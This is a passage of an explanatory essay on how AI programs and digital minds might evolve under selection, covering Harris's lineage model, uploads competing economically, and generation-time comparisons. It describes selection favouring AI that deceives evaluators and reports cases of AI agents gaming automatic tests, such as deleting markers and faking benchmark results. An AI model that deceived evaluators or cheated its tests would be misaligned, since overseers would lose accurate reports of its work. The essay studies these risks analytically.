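A program can be very successful and still design poor successors. Harris therefore measures a program's prospects by its lineage exponent, the long-run growth of its lineage per generation. If one unit of a program has *Z*(*t*) units of descendants after *t* generations, the exponent is

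*g* = the limit of *Z*(*t*)^(1/*t*) as *t* grows

Small differences in growth per generation eventually determine which lineage dominates. If one lineage grows by a factor of 1.05 per generation and another by 1.04, the ratio of their sizes is multiplied by 1.05/1.04, or about 1.0096, each generation. If they start at equal size, the first is 100 times as large as the second after about 481 generations and makes up 99% of their combined population. This can happen even if the number of computers stays fixed, because the lineages' shares depend only on the ratio between them.

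An early lead makes little difference in the long run. A lineage that grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation will overtake one that doubles in its first generation and then grows by 1.04, within 70 generations. Fluctuating growth also puts a lineage at a disadvantage, because growth factors multiply across generations. A lineage that grows by 1.3 and 0.832 in alternate generations has an average factor of 1.066, but over two generations it grows by 1.3 × 0.832 = 1.0816, the same as steady growth of 1.04, so it loses to a lineage that grows by a steady 1.05. Natural selection in Avida likewise sometimes favoured programs that copied themselves more slowly but whose offspring survived mutation better.

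A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's and so must grow at least as fast in the long run. If every program has a well-defined exponent, any branch whose exponent falls below the original program's will eventually shrink to a negligible share of the population, although it may do well for a long time first. Some programs have no exponent, because their lineages alternate between fast and slow growth over longer and longer periods.

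Engineers have tried a similar idea in the Huxley–Gödel Machine. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), this system rates an agent by the combined performance of its descendants as well as its own. The system can only use descendants it has already tested, whereas Harris's exponent depends on all future generations.

### Why fitness can fall

Fitness doesn't have to rise over time in Harris's model, and it can fall to zero. Fitter programs leave more descendants under selection, but they may still design poor successors. In the Price equation, the part due to design can be negative and outweigh the part due to selection. In the earlier population that was half honest and half deceptive, selection alone raised mean fitness from 1.1 to about 1.109. If every successor were also 10% less fit than its parent, mean fitness would instead fall to about 0.998.

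Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and produces only further locked copies.

Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 1.5 and a tenth of every program's offspring are locked copies. A program that reaches 1.5 founds a locked lineage that grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation. Unlocked programs can put at most 90% of their offspring into new designs, so as a group they grow by a factor of at most 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. Locked copies of less fit programs also grow more slowly, so the best locked copies take over. If programs approach 1.5 without reaching it, average fitness still approaches 1.5.

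Ordinary copying does not ensure that mean fitness stops rising and falling. If a program has a 10% chance of copying itself but the copy is free to design something else, only a tenth of the copy's own offspring are sure to be as fit as it is. Harris can then guarantee only that mean fitness, averaged geometrically over many generations, stays above a tenth of the maximum.

The guarantee also has a drawback, because the share of programs that still design anything new shrinks towards zero as locked copies take over. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine is a less drastic safeguard, because it preserves old agents and lets any of them produce new designs.

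The upper limit on fitness is also necessary. Without it, a new program might be so successful that its offspring outnumber all the earlier locked copies. If most of those offspring are failures, most of the population suddenly becomes unfit, and this can happen repeatedly.

### Selection for deceiving evaluators

So far the model does not say whether a fit program is good for people. To study this, Harris splits fitness into two parts that add up:

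fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

Deception here means anything that makes a program look more useful to its evaluators than it is. Harris assumes that the two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse at designing capable successors. Under the two conditions above, total fitness approaches its maximum. It can reach that maximum only if both parts do, so selection pushes capability and deception to the highest levels programs can reach.

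For example, suppose capability can contribute up to 1.0 to fitness and deception up to 0.3. A locked lineage of fully capable, honest programs then has a fitness of 1.0, while an equally capable lineage that also deceives as well as possible has a fitness of 1.3. After 20 generations, the deceptive lineage has grown 190 times as much. Selection favours deception in this case without reducing capability, so evaluators who saw AI systems becoming more capable would have no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

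In the argument about domestication, Boudry and Friederich doubted that deception would build up over generations without developers stopping it. In Harris's model it does build up, because developers reward it when they judge programs. This can happen even if no program is deceptive at the start, as long as some occasionally design successors that are slightly better at fooling people.

However, Boudry disputes the model's assumption that deception raises fitness, pointing out that developers retrain AI models that deceive. If developers catch deception often enough, it lowers fitness and selection works against it. Deception might also take effort away from a program's work. Selection would then favour deception only up to the point where the lost work lowered fitness more than the deception raised it.

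### Catastrophe at maximal fitness

Selection could also maximise fitness without making people safe. Harris gives each program a utility, its value to people, which may be only loosely related to its fitness. If average utility changes smoothly with fitness and cannot fall below some limit, the expected utility of the population approaches the average utility of programs with maximal fitness. That utility may be low if people have rewarded the wrong thing.

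Even this guarantee disappears if there is no limit to how low utility can get. Nearly all programs end up close to maximal fitness, but a tiny share may not. Suppose one program in a million does a billion times as much harm as an ordinary program does good. The average harm per program is then about 1,000 times the good an ordinary program does. Making bad programs rarer helps only if the harm each can do does not grow faster than their numbers shrink.

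People can give a dangerous program a fitness of zero by refusing to copy it, but this only prevents it from having descendants. The program has already run by then, and if it was able to cause a catastrophe, it may already have done so.

### Objective tasks instead of human judgement

Harris tentatively suggests that people should allot resources according to objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, and that fitness should have an upper limit. If human opinion doesn't affect how many descendants a program has, charming or misleading human evaluators adds nothing to its fitness, so selection no longer favours doing so. The share of tasks solved on a benchmark meets both requirements, since it is objective and can't exceed 100%.

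The remedy would deal with part of the sycophancy problem, because a program that gets computing time by factoring numbers cannot raise its score with flattery.

Harris acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the task. The agent that deleted the markers was scored automatically, with no human judge. Import AI (2025) describes an AI system for speeding up graphics processor code that produced some bogus results by cheating the evaluation. In Avida, organisms evolved to pass an automatic test by not replicating while it ran.

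Cheating a test is also closer to deceiving a person than the remedy implies. People use test scores to decide which programs to use, so a program that fakes its score misleads them too, even if selection never favoured misleading people as such. People discovered the deleted markers by reading the code. If Harris's rule had meant that nobody looked beyond the score, an agent that deleted them could have had many descendants.

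People could keep inspecting programs without making their opinions part of the fitness score. If they find cheating, they can correct the test for the whole population, as Sims did when his falling towers scored well. This selects less strongly for programs that fool inspectors than having inspectors score each program would. Some selection for fooling them remains, because an undetected cheat keeps its advantage for longer.

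An automatic score may also depend on human judgement. The paper-reviewing agents in *Hyperagents* earned points for predicting which papers human reviewers had accepted, so a computer could mark their answers. But the agents learned whatever biases the reviewers had. Many things people want from AI, such as honest advice, have no obvious test that doesn't rely on somebody's opinion.

Another approach is to let the evaluators evolve too. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system in which AI reviewers improve alongside the AI agents whose work they grade. Each reviewer stays fixed for a while before a new one replaces it, so that the agents have a stable target. The share of papers by AI writers that a panel of reviewers accepted rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, which could mean that the papers became better or only more persuasive. The researchers also trained a reviewer on AI-written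 papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, and the new one became equally strict with human and machine authors. Evolving evaluators may therefore close some loopholes, but people then give up part of their control over fitness, which is the one thing they control in Harris's model.

### What the model leaves out

Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people and other programs do. Each program's fitness is fixed regardless of what else is in the population, so nothing like Tierra's parasites could arise. If AI systems helped one another pass evaluations, deception could also spread in ways the model does not cover.

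The main theorems describe what happens as the number of generations grows without limit. They don't show how soon a population reaches that outcome, and people may change the rules or lose control of the computers long before it does.

The tree also doesn't allow branches to join. In reality, developers combine code from different systems, and agents can copy a rival's methods. A failing lineage could then recover by adopting a successful design from another lineage, so its lineage exponent would no longer be limited by what its own ancestors could have designed. Such exchanges could also spread a trick for fooling evaluators to previously honest lineages.

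## Digital minds in unregulated long-run competition

Harris's programs might have no inner life. Several philosophers and economists have asked what long-run competition would do to replicators that do have one, usually imagining uploads. An upload, also called an emulation or "em", is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The whole mind is the replicator, because a copy starts with the original's memories, skills and values. Nobody has made an upload, so this is a thought experiment. It assumes that minds copy themselves freely and compete for resources with no one in charge, as in Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's ecosystem scenario.

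### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known pessimistic account in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. He argued that evolution might keep producing more intelligent and complex things while eliminating every kind of being that people care about, so it does not necessarily lead towards more worthwhile forms of life.

The argument starts from the fact that an upload can copy itself as fast as somebody can supply the hardware, while raising a child takes about twenty years. If even a few uploads want many copies, their numbers can grow faster than the economy, and income per mind falls. It stops falling near subsistence, which for an upload is roughly the cost of its computer and electricity. From then on, a mind that spends anything beyond subsistence on itself can afford fewer copies than one that doesn't.

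Unregulated competition among uploads puts leisure at risk. People probably enjoy games, art, dancing and conversation because these things once helped their ancestors to survive and find partners, partly by serving as signals. Dancing all night, for example, shows a level of energy that a weaker person cannot easily fake. Uploads could prove their abilities with less effort, for instance by letting a trusted auditor test them. Even if wasteful displays survived, they might not be enjoyable, since destroying valuable goods also shows that a person is rich. Once play and art no longer work as signals, a taste for them is only a disadvantage. Bostrom imagined that the fittest minds might do nothing but dull, repetitive work for tiny gains in output.

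In his other scenario, minds gradually split into separate modules. An upload could hire specialised modules to handle arithmetic, language or even decisions about the upload's own life. A module that served millions of customers would probably do its one job better than a general-purpose mind, so more efficient rivals would slowly outnumber uploads that insisted on doing everything themselves. In the end, most thinking might take place in modules that trade with one another. If consciousness depends on how the parts of a mind fit together, it could disappear along the way, leaving a rich and growing economy with no conscious beings in it.

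Bostrom offered these scenarios as possibilities. Falling income follows almost directly from cheap copying, but the break-up of minds is much more speculative. Companies keep a lot of work in-house because dealing with suppliers takes time and money, and minds might keep many of their functions together for the same reason.

### Hanson's contract lawyer

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) argued that copying would drive down uploads' wages. He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her, but she agrees if the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living, even if it starts with a loan for its own hardware. The same reasoning applies to the next copy, and each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so the wage keeps falling until it reaches the lowest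 she would accept.

Suppose that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, that an upload's hardware costs $10,000, and that one upload finds life worth living on $30,000. Competition from her copies brings the wage down to $30,000. If an equally skilled upload is content with $12,000, his copies bring the wage down to $12,000, and her copies can't find work they would accept. Most contract lawyers are then copies of one man, who may be very unusual in how little he needs to be content.

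Wages would stop falling early if no capable upload thought copies worth making at a lower wage. Hanson doubts this would last, because copies inherit values almost perfectly and the least demanding uploads would soon predominate. Investors would speed up the process by lending to uploads with the most extreme values, who would be most likely to repay. Wages couldn't fall below subsistence, the point at which a further cut would make workers too unproductive to support themselves.

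Other values would change too. Some copies would take on risky projects, run out of money and lose their hardware. An upload that saw this as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening would take risks that others refused. The wish for children would probably decline, because a copied adult, unlike a child, can work immediately.

However, Hanson doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Those that copied themselves recklessly would be numerous for a while, then lose out to lineages whose investments earned better long-term returns. Leisure can be such an investment. If a lawyer does better work after a weekend off, selection favours taking weekends off, but it works against any time off that costs more than it earns.

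Hanson later expanded the idea into a detailed forecast in *The Age of Em*, in which employers train one em for a job and copy it a million times, ems displace humans in most jobs, and the economy may double every few weeks. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* explains that ems might become so powerful because they could think faster on faster hardware and be copied repeatedly. An economy that doubled every four weeks would be about 8,000 times as large after a year. Wages could still fall if the number of ems grew even faster.

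### Whether the copies would enjoy their lives

Hanson does not think this future would be bad for the uploads. They choose to make copies, and he compares them to parents who would rather have children than a richer life without them. Poverty might also be less unpleasant for an upload than for a human, since a comfortable virtual home could be cheap and an upload need not feel hunger or fall ill.

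The argument from choice has some force, because a new copy has the same values as the mind that decided to make it. But selection favours willingness to keep working and copying, whatever the motive. One upload may accept a hard life because it enjoys the work, and another because it dreads being switched off. If both work equally well for the same pay, selection favours neither. Most surviving uploads might then say their lives are worth living, but this would be weak evidence that they enjoy them.

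Some copies would have no choice. Hanson warns that a pirate who stole one copy of an upload could force millions of illicit copies to work as slaves. He also expects that, if drugs or torture could change an upload's values, somebody might use them, restarting from the same backup after each failed attempt.

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom (2014) asks whether a typical emulation would enjoy working hard or suffer from it, and warns readers not to answer by imagining themselves in its place. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but an emulation could be different. He argues that its owner could adjust its mood with the digital equivalent of drugs, so the outcome would depend on which moods were most productive. Most people today are fairly happy, which suggests that some happiness was useful to their ancestors. But cheerfulness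 may have been useful partly because it showed others that a person was doing well, and emulations might not need that signal.

### Growing now and spending later

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, challenged the assumption that competition erodes values until only self-interest remains. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people and one that wants to fill it with copies of itself both need to survive, gather resources and defend themselves. The first can therefore follow the same growth strategy as the second for as long as competition lasts, and create its happy people afterwards. If they behave alike until then, they grow at the same rate, so the covariance between ultimate aims and growth is zero.

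Christiano gives two reasons why evolution hasn't worked like this so far. Animals don't plan backwards from distant goals, so natural selection favoured immediate drives that usually led to offspring. Humans can plan further ahead, but they can't reliably pass on their values. Children form their own opinions, and a charitable foundation must hire staff whose views gradually replace the founder's. Digital minds might plan over very long periods and give their successors exactly the values they choose.

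Selection would then favour patience, because those who care about the distant future save more and eventually own most of the wealth. Christiano expects their values to be fairly altruistic, because most selfish wishes concern the near future. He also thinks altruists could create most of the value in the world with 1% of its resources, since few others would be trying to do so.

The argument for patience is more convincing than the argument for altruism. A patient mind might still want to build monuments to itself. Christiano also concedes that his impressions of what people want in the long run come mainly from academics and intellectuals. *Should we expect the future to be good* breaks his argument into premises and concludes with deep uncertainty, because many unknown factors will interact to shape the future.

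### What it costs to spend early

Few people would want to postpone everything they value for thousands of years. A group that spends some of its resources on the way will grow more slowly than its rivals, but the loss can be small. Let *g* be the growth rate of a group that reinvests everything, and let *s* be the share of growth that another group spends on things it enjoys. If they start at equal size, then after *t* years

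size of the spending group / size of its rival = *e*^(−*sgt*)

If growth is 10% a year and the spending group spends 1% of it, *sg* is 0.001. The ratio then halves every ln(2)/0.001 years, or about 690 years. (This assumes continuous growth. If growth is added once a year, the figure is about 760.) After 10,000 years, the spending group would be about 1/22,000 the size of its rival.

The amount of growth matters more than the number of years. If a group diverts 1% of its resources from growth and so grows 1% more slowly than its rival, its size relative to the rival halves each time the rival doubles 100 times. In an economy that doubled every four weeks, 100 doublings would take less than eight years.

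But 100 doublings multiply the rival's size by about 10^30, and physical resources would not allow many more. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. All the starlight from a few billion galaxies, very roughly the number that a civilisation could ever reach, would supply about 10^34 times as much. If resources grow by that factor and then stop, the relative size of a group that spent a constant share all along is (10^34)^(−*s*):

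| Share of growth spent along the way | Final size relative to a rival that spent nothing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.04% |

Digital minds could therefore devote a little of their growth to enjoyment throughout the whole expansion without falling far behind. Those that set aside a tenth of their growth for leisure would nearly disappear relative to those that set aside none. More energy-efficient technology would allow further doublings, which would make the losses larger.

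Limits on expansion protect the slower group only if it can keep what it already has. If stronger groups can take its resources, or if minds have to keep bidding to rent computers, competition continues after growth has ended and a small disadvantage keeps compounding. Most of Hanson's uploads would be in this position, because they own little and live on their wages.

A group's share of the population can shrink while the group itself grows. In the first example, the spending group is still growing by 9.9% a year when it is half its rival's size. *On Evolved Values*, from Hanson's blog, accepts that people may choose to pursue their present values rather than try to win the evolutionary game, provided they also accept that tendencies like theirs will become less common. That choice may be reasonable if the more numerous groups leave them alone.

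### The race into space

The spend-later argument is harder to defend where resources go to whoever arrives first. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who send "seeds" from one oasis, such as a star, to the next. Each seed that survives the journey founds a colony, which grows for a time and then launches seeds of its own. In the model, nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases.

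Suppose a colony could wait until it had enough resources to launch 1,000 seeds, of which one in a hundred would survive. It would leave ten successors. A colony that launched only 100 seeds would leave just one, but it could launch them sooner, so its descendants would pull ahead. At the very front, selection therefore favours the strategy that solves

maximise *x* / *T*, subject to *N* / *A* ≥ 1

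where *x* is the distance between one colony and the next, *T* is the time between them, *N* is the number of seeds launched and *A* is the number needed for one to survive. The colonists in front convert nearly all their growth into speed and leave an average of one successor each. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up, so the model predicts large regions with few inhabitants and plenty of unused resources.

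Colonists who wanted to create happy lives could join this race and wait to act on their values until no empty oases remained within reach. Their seeds would have to carry instructions for what to do then, but these would be tiny compared with the engines, fuel and technical knowledge that any seed needs. If the instructions slowed a seed by one part in a trillion, then after travelling 10 billion light years it would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is less than four days at close to the speed of light. Luck would affect the outcome of the race far more than that delay.

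Even this delay would eventually be decisive in an endless universe, but the race has to end because cosmic expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. The seeds would also have to keep their purpose through every generation of copying. Computers copy so exactly that accidental changes would be rare, but a deliberate change of mind is harder to rule out.

The strength of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races* points out that settlers in Hanson's model travel short distances, which leaves time for many generations to evolve, whereas settlers who travel very far at a time would go through few generations. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide takes 10,000 generations in steps of ten light years, but only one if a seed flies straight across.

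Selection for expansive values could work within a civilisation or between civilisations. Within a civilisation, the groups most eager to expand would come to control most of the resources, unless the civilisation fixed its values beforehand. Between civilisations, the most expansive would claim the most territory, but there may be few civilisations, and they may never meet. Selection therefore probably has more competition to act on within a civilisation. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* argues that this selection may begin before a civilisation expands into space, because a series of nearly winner-takes-all races narrows the range of values among those who shape a space-faring civilisation.

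### Values that put their holders at a disadvantage

Patience helps only competitors who are willing to do whatever their rivals do. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates two problems that writers on this subject often treat as one. The first is like an arms race in which every side would prefer smaller arsenals, so all would gain from an agreement. The second is a rival that likes the race for its own sake, in which case an agreement doesn't help.

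He calls such rivals, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, "locusts". A locust would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Agents with any other use for that galaxy would hesitate, and they have nothing to offer the locust in exchange for slowing down. Space settlement may not reward such waste, in which case locusts have no particular advantage.

Carlsmith lists other ways that good values might put agents at a disadvantage. Such agents might refuse to lie or steal, have vulnerable biological humans to protect, stop to consider whether they are making a mistake, or spend resources on making sure that their successors share their values. These handicaps seem more likely than locusts because each already exists among people and organisations.

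If the fastest way to grow involves suffering, agents that want to prevent suffering are at a particular disadvantage, because they cannot copy the winning strategy without causing what they oppose. An agent that cares only about creating happiness, or paperclips, does not have this problem. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* warns that advanced AI might make wide use of subroutines similar enough to the brain's pain programs to suffer, because their owners may care more about profit and power than about pity. It gives a probability of about 70% that human colonisation of space would cause more suffering than it prevents. This is a personal estimate that does not count happiness.

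How much damage locusts could do depends largely on whether settled groups could defend themselves. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at about 80%, and so estimates that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about this. Nobody has experience of interstellar war, so the 80% is little more than a guess.

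### Whether consciousness would survive

If agents who value consciousness keep enough resources, they can create conscious minds when the competition ends, whether or not such minds are productive. Without such agents, consciousness can persist only if it helps the minds that have it to copy themselves, or at least doesn't hinder them.

Carlsmith thinks consciousness might survive such competition. Any agent that builds spaceships and outwits rivals has to model the world and itself, and every mind that can do this may be conscious. If so, even a world of agents that only consume and spread would be full of conscious beings. But consciousness might instead depend on some peculiarity of how brains work, and engineers might find a way to get the same abilities without it.

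Usefulness alone would not save consciousness. Horses were useful on farms until tractors did the same work more cheaply. Consciousness is safe from selection only if nothing else can do what it does with fewer resources, and nobody knows whether that is the case.

A trait with no useful function could also last a long time if it used almost no resources. Cave fish lose their eyes partly because mutations that damage them do no harm in the dark. Copying an upload exactly would introduce no such mutations, so its consciousness could persist through any number of generations. The danger would come from redesigning the mind to save computing time, especially if no test could show what the new design had lost.

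Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure. Minds need some way to tell success from failure, but this may depend more on the difference between two feelings than on how pleasant either is. A mind that went from delight to mere contentment when it made a mistake might learn as well as one that went from calm to pain. If the two were equally productive, selection would favour neither, and even a slight preference among the people who make such minds could determine which kind they made, without slowing growth. If pain worked better, preventing it would mean accepting slower growth or stopping others from using it.

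### Control by a single authority

Bostrom concluded that if evolution is heading for one of his scenarios, only coordinated control could prevent it. This would require what he called a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level that no rival could threaten. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could forbid people to create certain kinds of mind, or use taxes and subsidies to change which kinds leave the most copies.

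Suppose minds that spend some time playing make 5% fewer copies than minds that only work, and a region has equal numbers of both. Its government could take 2.5% of the workers' resources and give them to the playful minds. Both would then make the same number of copies, and play would no longer decline. But a neighbouring region with only workers and no such tax would make about 2.6% more copies per generation. The taxing region would fall to half its neighbour's size in about 27 generations. This is why Bostrom thought that local policies would fail, and that the authority would have to be in place before colonists went beyond its reach.

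Hanson agrees that a ban in one country would only delay uploads, because another country would develop them, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion and would allow copying. Computers would keep improving during the delay, so the change would be more sudden when it came, and the first uploads would have a bigger lead over everyone else. If voters demanded action, he would tax copying to help those who lost out, such as displaced workers. He did not intend the tax to preserve leisure or consciousness among the uploads. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the character of future colonists would depend on how strongly their civilisation coordinated during a crucial era. Under weak coordination, competition would select their values much as it does in biology.

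A single authority could do more harm than the competition it prevented. Carlsmith warns of totalitarian rule, and of a stagnant world in which those in power suppress every newcomer, as guilds and monopolies tend to do. The authority would also have to prevent competition from restarting among its own officials and departments, perhaps for millions of years. He still thinks the best futures would need considerable control, at least over agents with locust-like values. Banning the creation of those agents would interfere with far fewer lives than requiring a licence for every copy, but it would be enough only if most other values could compete without help.

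## How fast digital and biological populations evolve

An Avida organism can reproduce in about four seconds, while a human generation lasts about 27 years, roughly 200 million times as long. The pace of evolution also depends on the strength of selection, the size of the population and the supply of useful heritable variation, so software does not necessarily evolve 200 million times as fast.

### How long a favoured variant takes to spread

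Suppose that one individual in a population of *N* has a mutation that gives it a small advantage *s*, so that an *s* of 0.01 means 1% more offspring than its rivals. Suppose too that the population is haploid, meaning that each individual has one copy of each gene, as bacteria do. Stephan (2025), in *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*, gives the time the mutation takes to spread from one individual to all but one as

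*t* ≈ (2/*s*) ln *N* generations

The formula follows from the ratio of individuals with the mutation to those without it, which grows by a factor of about *e*^*s* each generation. The ratio starts near 1 to *N* and ends near *N* to 1, so it grows by a factor of *N*² overall. Setting *e*^(*st*) equal to *N*² gives the formula.

If *s* is 0.01 and *N* is one million, the variant takes 200 × 13.8, or about 2,760 generations. It stays below 1% of the population for the first third of that time, so a harmful variant could spread for more than 900 generations before reaching that level. A variant with a 10% advantage would need only about a tenth as long. Population size makes much less difference, since reducing it from a million to 1,000 would only halve the time.

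These 2,760 generations can take hours or millennia:

- Humans would need about 75,000 years. Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023), in *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, estimate an average generation of 26.9 years. The result is only a rough guide, because humans have two copies of most genes.
- The bacterium *E. coli* would need about 14 months at 6.6 generations a day, its rate in a long-running experiment by Richard Lenski.
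- Tierra would need less than two nights, since Ray reports more than 1,500 generations overnight.
- Avida would need about 3.3 hours. Moreno, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale*, put its speed at about 20,000 generations a day on one processor.

Tierra's populations had only 300 to 1,000 creatures, so such a variant could have spread in a single night. But a useful mutation may take a long time to appear in a small population, and most useful mutations die out by chance while they are still rare. Wilke's *The Speed of Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations* analyses a model in which a mutation with a 1% advantage has at most about a 2% chance of spreading, so it would have to arise at least about 50 times, on average, before it succeeded.

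### Lenski's long-term experiment

Lenski, who also led the Avida study of the EQU function, founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single strain in February 1988. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh liquid, and every 75 days, or about 500 generations, they freeze samples (Fox and Lenski 2015, *From Here to Eternity*). After each transfer, the bacteria multiply a hundredfold before their sugar runs out, which takes about 6.64 doublings (log₂ 100), according to *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli*. The bacteria do not exchange genes, so all their variation comes from spontaneous mutations (Lenski, *What is adaptation by natural selection?*).

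Researchers can use the frozen samples to compare the formula with a real case. Stanek, Cooper and Lenski (2009), in *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment*, found a mutation that raised fitness by about 5% when they put it into the original strain. None of 51 bacteria sampled from generation 500 had it. By generation 1,000, 45% of the sample had it, and by generation 1,500, 97% did.

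The mutation probably spread more slowly than its 5% advantage would suggest. When the researchers took bacteria from generation 1,000 and had those with the mutation compete against those without it, the average advantage was only 0.75%, evidently because many of the rivals had gained other useful mutations. Biologists call this clonal interference. In an asexual population, two useful mutations that arise in different individuals cannot combine, so one lineage has to displace the other.

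Clonal interference limits how much a population gains from being large. Wilke finds that in small populations, doubling the number of individuals doubles the speed of adaptation, because it doubles the supply of useful mutations. In large populations, the speed grows roughly with the logarithm of population size. If one birth in 100,000 produces a useful mutation and harmful mutations can be ignored, Wilke's formulas imply that interference starts to matter at about 5,800 individuals. Under the same assumptions, a population of a billion adapts only about three times as fast as a population of a million.

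Larger populations still produce more mutants for selection to act on. Moreno and colleagues point out that Avida and one of Lenski's flasks have similar numbers of births per day, about 200 million each. Avida has 10,000 organisms that go through 20,000 generations a day, while the flask has an effective population of 30 million bacteria that go through fewer than seven.

### Generation times compared

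For some of the systems in this table, "generation" is only an analogy, because people or experimental software decide when the next version appears.

| Population | What counts as a generation | Approximate length | Literal or analogy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | A program copies itself | Under 30 seconds, if a night is 12 hours | Literal | Ray |
| Avida | A program copies itself | 4 seconds | Literal | Moreno and colleagues |
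| BFF | A tape overwrites another | Two rounds of pairings while replicators are rare; the time depends on the computer | Literal | Estimate from the rules described by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues |
| Malware variants | An author changes the program | Irregular, because viruses need direct intervention to evolve | Analogy | Lenski and colleagues |
| Language-model agents | An agent rewrites its own code | At least 4 hours in the Darwin Gödel Machine | Analogy | Estimate from the run time reported by Zhang and colleagues |
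| Commercial models | A developer replaces its main model | 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Analogy | OpenAI's release dates |
| *E. coli* | A cell divides | 3.6 hours in Lenski's flasks, 20 minutes in continuous culture | Literal | *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli*; Moreno and colleagues |
| Humans | From parents' birth to child's birth | 27 years | Literal | Wang and colleagues |

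Software can go through generations far faster on newer hardware. Moreno and colleagues ran a simple evolving population on a chip with 850,000 processors and reached more than a million generations a minute. At that rate, 2,760 generations take less than a fifth of a second.

At the other extreme, 2,760 generations of commercial models would take about 3,450 years if each lasted 15 months. Selection as weak as 1% between releases can therefore explain very little of how these models have changed. They have changed through much stronger selection and through direct changes by developers.

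### Why generations per hour mislead

The fastest replicators are fast partly because they are tiny, which leaves them little to vary. Tierra's shortest self-sufficient creature had 22 instructions of five bits each, so it had only 110 possible single-bit mutants. A population of 300 in which a quarter of the creatures mutated each generation would probably try all of them within about ten generations. *E. coli* reproduces more slowly, but its genome has about 4.6 million letters, each of which can change to three others, so it has nearly 14 million possible single-letter mutants.

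Even a large supply of variants may not include useful ones. Lenski and colleagues rewarded some Avida populations only for EQU. These populations had smaller genomes and faster generations than the others, but never evolved EQU. In the bacterial experiment, one population took more than 30,000 generations to begin feeding on citrate, which had been in the liquid from the start. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* calls this a key discovery of the experiment. Avida runs 30,000 generations in a day and a half, but that speed would not help if the necessary intermediate steps brought no advantage.

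Large AI models have much more to vary, but they are slow to copy. Sending a model with 14 billion parameters takes 37 minutes, longer than *E. coli* takes to divide in good conditions. For a lineage of 2,760 generations, the file transfers alone would take 71 days. Copying within a data centre is quicker, but each running copy still needs expensive hardware.

Testing can take longer than copying. The Darwin Gödel Machine took an average of about four hours and $275 per new agent, and even its full set of 200 tasks can't reliably distinguish agents of similar ability. A tester would need to give each agent about 39,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that one solves 51% of tasks and another 50% (at the usual 5% significance level). Breeders who test less can go through generations faster, but luck then has more influence on which variants they keep. Lenski's bacteria need no separate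 test, because growing in the flask tests millions of cells at once.

### What designed variation saves

A designer can skip many of these generations. Lenski's team could write a program for EQU directly, whereas Avida's populations took dozens or hundreds of steps to evolve one, and some never did. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI systems to have the same advantage over random mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* summarises their argument that a language model could identify which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them. It compares this to bacteria that acquire antibiotic resistance by taking up genes from other lineages rather than through new mutations.

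Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, tried to measure the advantage of directed variation. He collected 935 published experiments in which researchers removed or changed part of an AI system and measured the effect. Of the 568 that removed a whole component, 13% improved performance, while 1% to 6% of mutations were beneficial in the organisms he used for comparison. On these figures, a directed change is at least twice, and perhaps 13 times, as likely to be useful as a random one.

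However, this is weak evidence about design, because researchers often remove a component to show that a finished system needs it rather than to improve the system. The result also depended on how Spiro gathered the data. None of the 140 experiments he selected by hand showed an improvement, compared with 15.3% of the 795 that a language model extracted.

The percentage of useful changes also doesn't measure how large they are. A random mutation in Avida usually replaces one instruction, but an AI agent can add a whole tool in one step. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its best score in 80 rounds. One such generation can produce as much improvement as many bacterial generations, but the ratio varies with how well the designer understands the problem.

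Inherited learning also saves time. A bacterium cannot pass on what it learns during its life, but an agent can leave notes for its successors, as the small models in Anthropic's copying experiments did. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research lists this inheritance of acquired traits, along with improvement by design, among the reasons AI could evolve faster than living things, a potential speed that Steels calls "deeply alarming".

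Developers can also make a change common without it having to spread. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, GPT-5's traits reached most ChatGPT users almost at once. The spread-time formula doesn't apply to such a change, because the new version didn't have to outcompete the old one copy by copy.

### Whether culture and law can keep up

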